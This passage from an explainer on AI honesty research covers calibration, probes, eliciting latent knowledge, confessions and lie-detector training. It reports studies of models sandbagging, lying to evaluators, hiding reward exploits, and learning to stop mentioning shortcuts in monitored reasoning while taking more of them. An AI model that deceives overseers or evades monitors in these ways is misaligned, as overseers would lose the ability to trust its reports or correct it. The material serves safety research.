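For Llama and Vicuna, the temperature fitted on other data was worse than no correction. For OLMo it worked about as well as the one fitted on matching data, so the problem varies a lot between models. In the *BaseCal* experiments with Llama, calibration error was also higher, by 0.089 on average, when a temperature fitted on one set of questions was used on another. The version of BaseCal that needs less compute did about as well on new sets as on familiar ones.

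A fitted temperature corrects for everything that separates confidence from accuracy, including how hard the questions are, so it can make calibration worse when the difficulty changes. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), researchers fitted a temperature to a nearly constant confidence signal from a model that answers questions about images. On clear images, the model was slightly underconfident, and a temperature of 0.5 lowered its calibration error from 0.090 to 0.002. On very dark images, where the model was already far too confident, the same temperature raised the error from 0.650 to 0.756.

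Jin and colleagues retrain the model to make its probabilities less extreme while keeping its answers accurate. Their method beat a temperature fitted to other data on three of the four models. But a temperature fitted to similar questions beat their method on all four, even when the retraining also used similar questions. If a developer knows what users will ask and has some marked answers, fitting a temperature works better and takes less compute.

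### When the probabilities are wrong from the start

A model can also describe the right probabilities but fail to choose according to them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between two options at random, with a 70% chance of the first. It chose the first in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

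On some of their tasks, the raw scores of the top two options differed by more than 14. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI caps it at 2. The gap also ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 across tasks, so no single temperature would have worked for all of them. In the open model OLMo-2, this kind of error grew with every stage of post-training.

Sometimes no temperature can correct a model's probabilities. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. The model gave heads a probability of 68%. Raising the temperature could lower this only to 50%, still a hundred times too high, and any temperature below 1 would raise the probability further.

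The researchers tried several corrections on 100 random processes of kinds the model hadn't trained on, such as the highest number in a roll of several dice. They measured how far the model's outputs were from the right distribution, beyond what chance would explain. The best method that didn't involve training removed 19% of the typical error, but it chose a separate temperature for each process using the right distribution, which a real user wouldn't have. Asking the model to write out the probabilities helped less, because the lists it wrote were as inaccurate as its choices. So asking for a description may not work with every model, even though GPT-4o's descriptions were accurate.

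Retraining removed 36% of the error. For each question, the model produced 64 outputs, and each one earned

2 × (the right probability of that outcome − its share of the other outputs)

If 70% of the other coin flips came up heads, another heads would receive a reward of 2 × (0.005 − 0.70) = −1.39, and a tails would receive 2 × (0.995 − 0.30) = 1.39. Training then makes tails more common until the shares are about right. In the coin example, training took at most a few hours and lowered the probability of heads from 68% to 4%, with almost no loss on two tests of general ability.

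That is still eight times too high, and most of the error on the unfamiliar processes remained. But retraining could move probability from heads to tails, which changing the temperature cannot do once the model gives the wrong side the higher probability.

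## Reading what a model knows from its internal activations

A language model can give the same answer to every question even when its internal calculations differ between questions. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 logic problems. Each had premises and a candidate conclusion, which followed from the premises in half the problems. The model answered "YES" to every problem.

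Decoding the answers can't undo this pooling. But the model computes each answer from its *activations*, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes the text. If those numbers differ between valid and invalid conclusions, someone with access to them can still tell the conclusions apart.

### Training and scoring a probe

The usual tool is a linear probe. Write h for the activations at one layer and one position in the text. The probe turns them into a probability:

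1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own weight. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b that give the best average logarithmic score on examples with known answers, usually with a penalty for large weights. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model. Researchers then test the probe on examples they didn't use to fit it.

The logic problems used 30 logical structures, each written about 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the 30th, repeating this for each structure, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing particular arguments.

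The standard measure of success is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. If a probe scores three true statements 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, it orders five of the six true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. An AUROC of 0 means the order is exactly backward, which is just as informative as a perfect ordering to someone who knows to reverse it.

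The constant "YES" has an AUROC of 0.5. The probe on the same model reached 0.96.

### How much the outputs already reveal

The model's verdict can also be read from its output scores. The model computes a raw score for "YES" and another for "NO", and the gap between them distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The gap tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was always positive, so the model always answered "YES".

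Subtracting one fixed number from every gap raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adjusting the temperature couldn't have done this, because it never changes the top answer. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the subtraction, and letting the model reason in writing first raised accuracy to 90%, about the same as the probe's.

| Measure | 0.6B model | 4B model | 8B model |
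|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the gap between raw scores | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after shifting the gap | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". For both models, the probe added only about 0.01 beyond the raw scores.

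In a second task, the 0.6B model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. The probe's AUROC was only 0.58 on long routes, apparently because the model couldn't follow them and so had little knowledge for the probe to detect.

When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. A probe's high AUROC is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless researchers also show how well they can predict correctness without using the model's internal activations.

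### Two reporters that pass the same training

*Latent knowledge* is information that a model holds internally but doesn't report. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report this information when people can't check the answers. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People then choose actions whose predicted footage looks good.

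Some actions, such as swapping the diamond for a fake, might fool the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the swap to predict the footage correctly. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A linear probe is a very simple reporter.

The developers train the reporter on cases they understand and hope that it will be honest in the others. The argument against relying on this has five steps:

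1. The developers can supply correct answers only for cases that people can check.
2. In those cases, what is true and what a person would conclude from the footage are the same.
3. A reporter that translates the predictor's information into human terms therefore gives the same answers in training as one that predicts what a person would conclude.
4. Training that depends only on the answers can't favor either reporter.
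5. The two reporters disagree when the AI system fools the camera in a way that people can't detect, which is when the developers most need an honest answer.

Christiano and colleagues call the first reporter a "direct translator" and the second a "human simulator". Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so scores higher than the direct translator.

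*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can produce a system that imitates the evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, provided that it would make some elsewhere and the training method does not distinguish among systems that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every optimal system imitates the evaluator.

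The first result assumes indifference, but real training methods find some solutions much more easily than others. Christiano and colleagues thought that a reporter might well learn to translate, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening and translating could be the most natural way to use that inference. The theorem shows that correct answers in training can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how likely dishonesty is.

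### Attempts to favor the translator

Step 2 looks easiest to attack, because developers can sometimes know more than the footage reveals. Someone could secretly tamper with the camera and label the footage truthfully. A reporter that predicted ordinary viewers' beliefs would get these cases wrong.

The reporter could still predict what an ideally careful viewer would conclude. Such a viewer would check for every known flaw in the camera's software, even if there were a hundred. This reporter would pass the new training and still fail when the AI system exploits a physical effect that no human understands. AI assistants could help people understand more, but explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

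Since both reporters can answer the training questions equally well, another approach is to penalize some feature of the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the translator needs only something like a dictionary, so a penalty for complexity should favor the translator. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's representation of the world becomes larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so for a big enough predictor the penalty would favor the human simulator.

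A penalty for computation time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about it. The translator can reuse work the predictor has done, while the human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning from the footage. If the training cases are hard enough, the honest translator might be faster.

They rejected any proposal for which they could describe a plausible failure, however unlikely. This standard makes sense if a single failure could be catastrophic, but it means their counterexamples don't show that the proposals would fail in practice. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

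*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under several levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and later asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. Unlike ordinary training, this shows the model how the right answers change as oversight improves. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model could instead learn to satisfy the best evaluator used in training.

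### Looking for truth without labels

If human answers are the problem, one solution is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth through its logical properties. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations for both. They then looked for a probe that gave the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with the smallest possible value of

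[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Both terms can be computed without knowing the right answer. The first is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if the probe is confident that one of the two statements is false.

On ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each option equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on right answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's outputs (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models, so their results couldn't test the probes in the same way.

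Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, pointed out that many things besides truth have these logical properties. A probe can track any feature that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the word "banana", by outputting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has it, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. Both loss terms are then zero, so this probe is optimal whatever the true answers are.

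Probes also picked up features other than the model's knowledge in practice. In one experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each review. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them detected which word had been added instead. When the prompt said what somebody called Alice thought of each review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

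The Alice result matters more than the banana result because a probe that finds the opinion of someone mentioned in the text is doing what the human simulator would do. Farquhar and colleagues expected future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

Other researchers kept the labels but built models whose errors they could control. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Belrose and others trained models to make mistakes only in marked contexts. Probes on the middle layers usually indicated the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. This was a better test than adding misleading examples to a prompt, because the researchers had good reason to think the models knew the answers. But they had created the errors deliberately, and errors from ordinary training might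 look different inside a model.

### Questioning censored models

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, which gives researchers a more natural case to study. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions to test two open Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include, and another model checked those facts. The Qwen models often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered correctly, so they had at least some of the knowledge.

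Several simple methods brought out more of it:

- The researchers dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document, which quoted a censored "Chinese AI" and then introduced an "Unbiased AI".
- They put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt.
- They trained the model further on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored subjects.

The further training had the largest effect on the 8-billion-parameter model. Over ten answers to each question, it raised the share of facts that the model got right from 26% to 73%. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must already have stored them.

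Part of the gain from these methods may have come from disrupting the censorship rather than from making the model more honest, because filling the prompt with random chat and training on ordinary instructions also helped. The first two methods also worked on much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, but no method removed all the falsehoods.

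Casademunt and colleagues also compared ways of detecting which answers were false. They trained probes on 306 pairs of examples. In each pair, the model gave the same answer, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to be inaccurate. A simpler method was to show the censored model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate.

Plain questioning did nearly as well as having GPT-4.1-mini judge the answers. The probes did about as well as questioning for the smaller model and worse for the larger one, but took much less compute. The results of questioning depended on the wording. When the researchers directly asked the smaller model whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

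This is good evidence that censorship can distort a model's answers without stopping the model from recognizing the truth, and that people should try asking before they build a probe. But the researchers favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, where the knowledge is easier to elicit. The developers also apparently hadn't trained the models to resist this kind of questioning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that withholds what it knows about flaws in computer code and was further trained to resist elicitation. It withstood every method the researchers tried, although its written reasoning showed signs of the solution it was withholding.

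### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

A model can give the same wrong answer whether it is withholding the right one or never learned it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tried to distinguish these cases with an idea from criminal investigation. Investigators show a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to the true one.

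In Dingeto's version, the model reads a multiple-choice question, and the researcher records its activations at the end of each option. To find the probe's direction, the researcher uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, the researcher subtracts the average activations of the wrong options from those of the right one, then averages the differences across questions. On a new question, the model seems to recognize as correct the option whose activations point furthest in this direction. As few as ten correctly answered questions were enough to find a good direction.

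Dingeto told eight models to answer incorrectly. The probe still picked out the correct answer 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions the models couldn't answer, it found the correct answer only 28 to 40% of the time. If the probe were working out the answers from the wording of the options, it should have done well on these questions too.

The method also worked on models that had learned to hide their abilities, including two that other researchers had built. But in one model, unlearning (training meant to remove dangerous knowledge) lowered the probe's success from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers the model had never known. A little further training can restore some of the knowledge, so this drop doesn't prove that it is gone for good.

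The next table shows the AUROC for separating answers that a model was hiding from answers it didn't know.

| Model | Probe | Outputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingeto's own, trained to hide answers | 0.718 | 0.645 | not reported |
| Answers properly only after a password | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Trained with a safety method called circuit-breaking | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The last two models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, so those answers could be detected from the outputs without the probe. The probe helps more when a model is confident in its false answer. However, it requires an earlier version of the same model for comparison, and Dingeto successfully trained a model to evade it.

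### Truth, belief or something that goes with them

A probe can only read what a model has computed, so it can't recover truths the model has no information about. Even when a probe's output is correct, the probe may be reading something other than the model's belief. Researchers test which one it is reading by finding cases where the belief and the alternative would give different answers.

The probe may instead be detecting plausibility, since a false conclusion may sound odd whatever the premises are. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, the AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82, so the conclusion alone provided much of the signal. For false conclusions that swapped the roles of two things in a true one, it fell from 0.92 to 0.59, so in those cases the probe must mostly have been detecting whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

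A probe can also pick up the answer that the model is about to give. When a model lies about a question with two options, the right answer is always the one it doesn't give, so a probe can look perfect by reading the planned answer and reversing it. Dingeto found that a probe of this kind scored 0.985, but fell to chance when trained on honest answers and tested on dishonest ones. The probe based on differences between options did not fall to chance in the same test.

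Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how badly this confusion can mislead. The prompt gave a model a secret value, either 0 or 1, and training rewarded the model for telling the truth to an "ally" and the opposite to a "rival". A probe trained only on the ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival cases. In the ally cases, the truth and the answer the task calls for are identical, so the probe could have learned to read either. In the rival cases they are opposites, so a probe that reads the called-for answer perfectly would score 0 as a truth probe. The low score therefore need not mean that the model had learned to scramble the truth.

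When Jayabahu trained the probe on both kinds of cases, with the true values as labels, its AUROC was 1.000, so the secret value was still present in the activations. But this probe needed labelled examples of the model lying, which someone who hasn't yet caught the model lying won't have. The prompt also stated the value, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a version where the model had to work out the value, another probe reached 1.000 in the later layers, but that model had been told to deceive and did so only part of the time.

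A probe that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly may be measuring how hard the question is for models in general. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), probes predicted models' failures with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72. The share of five other models that failed the same question predicted these failures much better, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93.

The probe might also be detecting what people usually say. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests this with false statements that people believed in a past era. The direction of a probe that separated these from falsehoods nobody believed at the time was almost at a right angle to that of the truth probe. This suggests the model represents truth and popular belief differently, though according to the paper, its truth probe may still track how coherent or likely a statement is.

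A probe's reading can also change with the conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's first answers and kept the probe fixed while the user replied. The probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model ended up keeping. This could mean that the model's belief changed, or that the probe measures commitment to an answer.

A model might not use the information that a probe finds. Researchers test this by pushing the activations in the probe's direction and watching whether the answers change. When Dingeto pushed the activations at a wrong option this way, one model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for pushes in random directions. In Jayabahu's main experiment, pushing in the direction of the truth made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful, even though the probe identified the truth perfectly.

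### From known cases to cases nobody can check

Probes often work on new questions of a familiar kind. Dingeto found that a direction fitted to one set of questions lost at most five percentage points on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of factual truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on factual statements, worse than guessing.

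Training a probe on every kind of lie at once produced one that worked on all of them, so the model seems to have some general signal of truth. But this approach helps only if developers already have examples of each kind. Sycophancy may be especially hard to catch because further training changes how models represent it. Probes transferred between factual truth and sycophancy much better in base models than in chat models.

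Probes that do equally well on known cases can also disagree completely on others. Jayabahu trained two probes on ally cases for Llama-3.1-8B, using slightly different instructions to the model. When tested on further ally cases, both were right every time. On the same set of rival cases, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. This is a small-scale version of the problem with the two reporters, and checking the ally cases more carefully would not have revealed the disagreement.

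A linear probe can only add up activations, so it has no room to model a person's reasoning. That limit might keep it from acting as a human simulator when it is applied to a system that predicts camera footage. It offers less protection with a language model, which learns to predict human writing and so has to represent what people think. If the model has already worked out a person's opinion, the probe can read that opinion from the activations without simulating the person.

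The best available test of a probe uses cases where the experimenter knows the truth but the people who labeled the training data would get it wrong, and keeps those cases out of training. A probe fails if it reproduces the labelers' mistakes. A probe that passes could still be tracking what a better-informed person would conclude, in which case it would be wrong only on questions the experimenter can't answer either.

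## Rewarding disclosure and training with lie detectors

A developer can reward a model for disclosing what it knows instead of reading that knowledge from its activations. This is harder than rewarding accurate confidence. A program with access to the correct answer can score a stated confidence of 70%. But when a model reports that it followed every instruction, someone has to judge whether it did, and the rest of its training may have rewarded it for making bad answers look good.

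### Confessions that cost nothing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method for this, which the company tested on a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, it receives a further instruction to write a report on the answer, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including implicit ones, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties and difficult judgment calls.

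In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that it would only approximate the counts, but it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence of the letter, as if it had counted the words. In its confession, the model reported that it hadn't complied and that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

The answer earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score affects only the confession. Admitting a fault therefore can't lower the reward for the answer. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where wrongdoers can turn themselves in, collect a reward and still keep what they gained.

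A small calculation shows why the separation matters. Suppose the model has taken a shortcut, and a confession earns 1 point if the judge accepts it. The judge rejects a false denial with probability d and a true admission with probability e. Admitting the shortcut earns 1 − e on average and denying it earns 1 − d, so admitting earns more whenever d is greater than e. If d is 0.6 and e is 0.1, an admission earns 0.9 on average and a denial 0.4, even though the judge misses 40% of the lies.

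Now suppose a single reward covers both outputs, and the model loses 2 points if the shortcut is discovered, either because the model admits it or because the judge rejects a denial. An admission earns 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 and a denial earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8, so denying the shortcut now earns more, even with the same judge.

Ma and colleagues similarly separated the reward for an answer from the reward for its stated confidence. In confession training too, the model gains nothing by failing on purpose so that it has something to confess.

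### What the method assumes, and how it did

The judge has to reward honest confessions more than dishonest ones, often without knowing what the model did. OpenAI argues that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one coherent enough to convince the judge.

To test this, the researchers used a weaker model to calculate both rewards. The model being trained learned to give answers that exploited this weak judge. Their scores rose while a stronger evaluator found them less and less accurate. Meanwhile, the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure to comply. This is the best evidence for the method, because training with a judge that was easy to fool about the answers still produced honest confessions. But the training was small-scale, and a longer run would give the model more chances to find a false account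 that the judge accepts. OpenAI plans to test whether the honesty lasts.

The reward for confessing also has to stay separate from the reward for the answer. If a developer penalizes answers because the model confessed to faults in them, confessing lowers the model's reward again. Even choosing the version of a model that confesses to the fewest faults favors versions that hide them.

On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed is higher, because the model didn't break an instruction in every case. If it broke one in half the cases, for example, it left 8.8% of its violations unconfessed. The confessions remained effective when the model answered without written reasoning, so they weren't just summaries of its reasoning.

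According to OpenAI, nearly all the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. In such cases the model accurately reports a mistaken belief, so rewarding honesty more strongly wouldn't help. But it can be hard to tell whether a model is confused or hiding something well, and these tests didn't use a model that had learned to conceal its behavior in earlier training.

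### A second voice that reviews the first

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) did test such a model. The researchers add a small set of extra weights to a language model and keep them switched off while it answers. They then switch the weights on and ask for a review of the answer, which ends in "PASS" or "FAIL". Neither the user nor the main model sees the review, and training this "honest persona" can't change the main model's answers. OpenAI's method trains the same weights that produce the answers, so, as Dietz and colleagues point out, training for honesty could in theory make the answers worse.

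The persona learns from example reviews instead of a reward. To create them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that invited misbehavior. For example, a task might ask the model to give feedback on a user's essay, and the second set might tell it to avoid upsetting the user. After the target model answered under one set, Claude, which could see both sets, wrote a review.

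Without this extra information, the persona could become a "human simulator" that predicts what an outside reviewer would write. Dietz and colleagues concede that the persona probably still relies on some clues in the text.

The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had built for auditing exercises. They had trained it to exploit, and to deny exploiting, invented biases in its reward, such as a preference for answers that mention a country's population. Because the biases were invented, an outside reviewer had no reason to know about them.

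| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, original activations kept | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The ordinary Llama is the fairest comparison. It flagged nearly half the biased answers because they looked odd, so the persona's extra knowledge accounts for the improvement from 72% to 96%. The persona's written reviews are stronger evidence of that knowledge, because in them it often named the exact bias behind an answer. When told to talk about itself in an empty conversation, the persona often listed the biases it had learned to exploit.

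Another version did equally well after training that left out every topic related to exploiting rewards, so the persona hadn't simply memorized what such misbehavior looks like. However, Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best result from two to four wordings of the request.

The last row of the table complicates the idea that the persona reads the original model's thoughts. In the most accurate version, the extra weights are active while the model rereads the whole conversation, which slightly changes its activations. When the researchers kept the original activations, the persona did worse.

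The persona also outperformed a linear probe on Qwen3-14B. On kinds of misbehavior left out of training, it judged 90.6% of answers correctly, compared with 81.0% for the probe. But it was very bad at noticing made-up statistics unless its training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, leaving the persona nothing to disclose. The persona sometimes described a bias correctly but still concluded "PASS", on the grounds that exploiting it had been legitimate. An automated attacker could also get the persona to approve harmful answers, after about four attempts on average.

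Split Personality Training is closer to decoding than to an incentive, because a developer can add it afterward without changing the reward that distorted the answers. It needs examples in which the trainer knows what the model did and why, whereas confession training needs a judge that favors truthful confessions.

### Putting a lie detector into the training

A developer who has a probe that detects lies could use it to decide what to reward the model for. The detector would then be both a decoder and part of the incentive. As with the forecaster whose bonus depended on the decoded value, this can change the reports the detector was built to decode.

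In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when training with lie detectors makes a model honest. They created about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the background facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

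The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples, which they assumed careful, expensive reviewers had labeled correctly. In the remaining examples, answers that the probe flagged went to a careful reviewer, who penalized lies. The others went to a cheap reviewer, who was easy to fool and preferred the lies. Both reviewers were simple formulas, not people. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie that the probe caught earned −1, and a lie that it missed earned 2.

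If a model couldn't tell which lies the probe would miss, and the probe caught a share d of them, lying would earn

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

on average. The truth would then pay better as long as the probe caught more than a third of the lies. But a model that can find the lies the probe misses earns 2 points for each one, however rare they are. How honest the model becomes therefore depends on whether training finds them.

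Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out its own answers. The other learns only from fixed pairs of answers, so it never tries new ones. These are three of the resulting models:

| Training method | Lies the probe caught in the training data | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
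| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the probe caught less than about three quarters of them. This is far above the one third in the calculation, which fits with training reinforcing the particular lies the probe misses. With fixed pairs, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

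The strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model also affected how often models lied. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak one, about 90% of answers were lies that the probe missed. The starting models had already been trained to be honest, so staying close to them meant staying fairly honest. A strong penalty would be much less useful for a model that was deceptive to begin with.

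Training with detectors that caught over 90% of lies produced mostly honest models, but this honesty may have depended on gaps in what the reward model had learned. The reward model used in reinforcement learning learned the reviewers' preferences from their labels. If the detector misses very few lies, the reward model has too few examples to learn that reviewers prefer the missed lies. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more accurate information about the rewards, the trained models generally lied more.

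This made it unclear whether the method would work on larger models, which learn from fewer examples. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, letting each move about equally far from its starting point. With a probe that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. With less sensitive probes, larger reward models learned the preference for undetected lies better, but larger models also started out less deceptive, which offset this effect.

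This is encouraging, though 14% is still about one answer in seven, and the training always compared one true answer with one false one, which real training rarely does. The probes were also much less reliable on unfamiliar data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained them on one set of lies and set them to catch 90% of the lies in another, the probes also flagged more than 30% of the Qwen models' truthful answers. These false flags did surprisingly little damage to honesty. Penalizing every flagged answer without careful review worked about as well as the full method, even when the probe wrongly flagged up to half of the truthful answers. The experiment didn't measure how these penalties affect a model's other abilities.

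A developer could also subtract the probe's score directly from the reward, which neither paper tried. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Taufeeque and others, who found that models trained this way can learn to obscure their deception unless the penalty for drift is strong enough or the probe's score has enough weight.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is taking shortcuts, such as getting a program to pass its tests without solving the problem. This reasoning is a report on the model's conduct, and it is most useful when the model has no incentive to make it look good.

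*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that one model could catch far more of another model's shortcuts by reading that model's reasoning than by looking only at its actions and answers. Including this monitor in the reward made models more capable and better behaved under light training. But according to Cundy and Gleave, the reasoning also changed in ways that avoided setting off the monitor.

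Google later analyzed a small training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning and was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

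If training penalizes shortcuts that show up in the reasoning, a model can lose less reward by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. In this run, the second was apparently easier to learn. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that shortcut-taking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut also became weaker evidence that there wasn't one. Suppose 20% of the solutions used a shortcut at the start, this share grew by 26%, and honest solutions never mention shortcuts. At the start, about 1 in 37 solutions whose reasoning didn't mention a shortcut would have used one. By the end, about 1 in 9 would have. Honest solutions and silent shortcuts produce the same report, and this pooling increased during training.

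In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, though this inference rests on one small run and one comparison.

### Whether to train on detectors at all

Some researchers think developers should use detectors only to measure a model and never to train it. They worry most that developers couldn't tell whether the training had worked, because the detector would raise fewer alarms whether the model became honest or learned to lie in ways the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave could tell the difference because they had GPT-4o check each answer against the background facts. But a developer with a reliable check like that would hardly need the detector.

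Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes a broader argument against relying on penalties from an imperfect monitor. Suppose a model gains 1 point by breaking a safety rule and loses 10 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the model loses 2 points on average by breaking the rule. If further training helps the model evade the monitor and the detection rate falls to 5%, it gains half a point on average. More training can then make the model less safe. A better monitor helps for a while, but Baum expects a contest between monitor and model in which even one loss might be unacceptable to developers.

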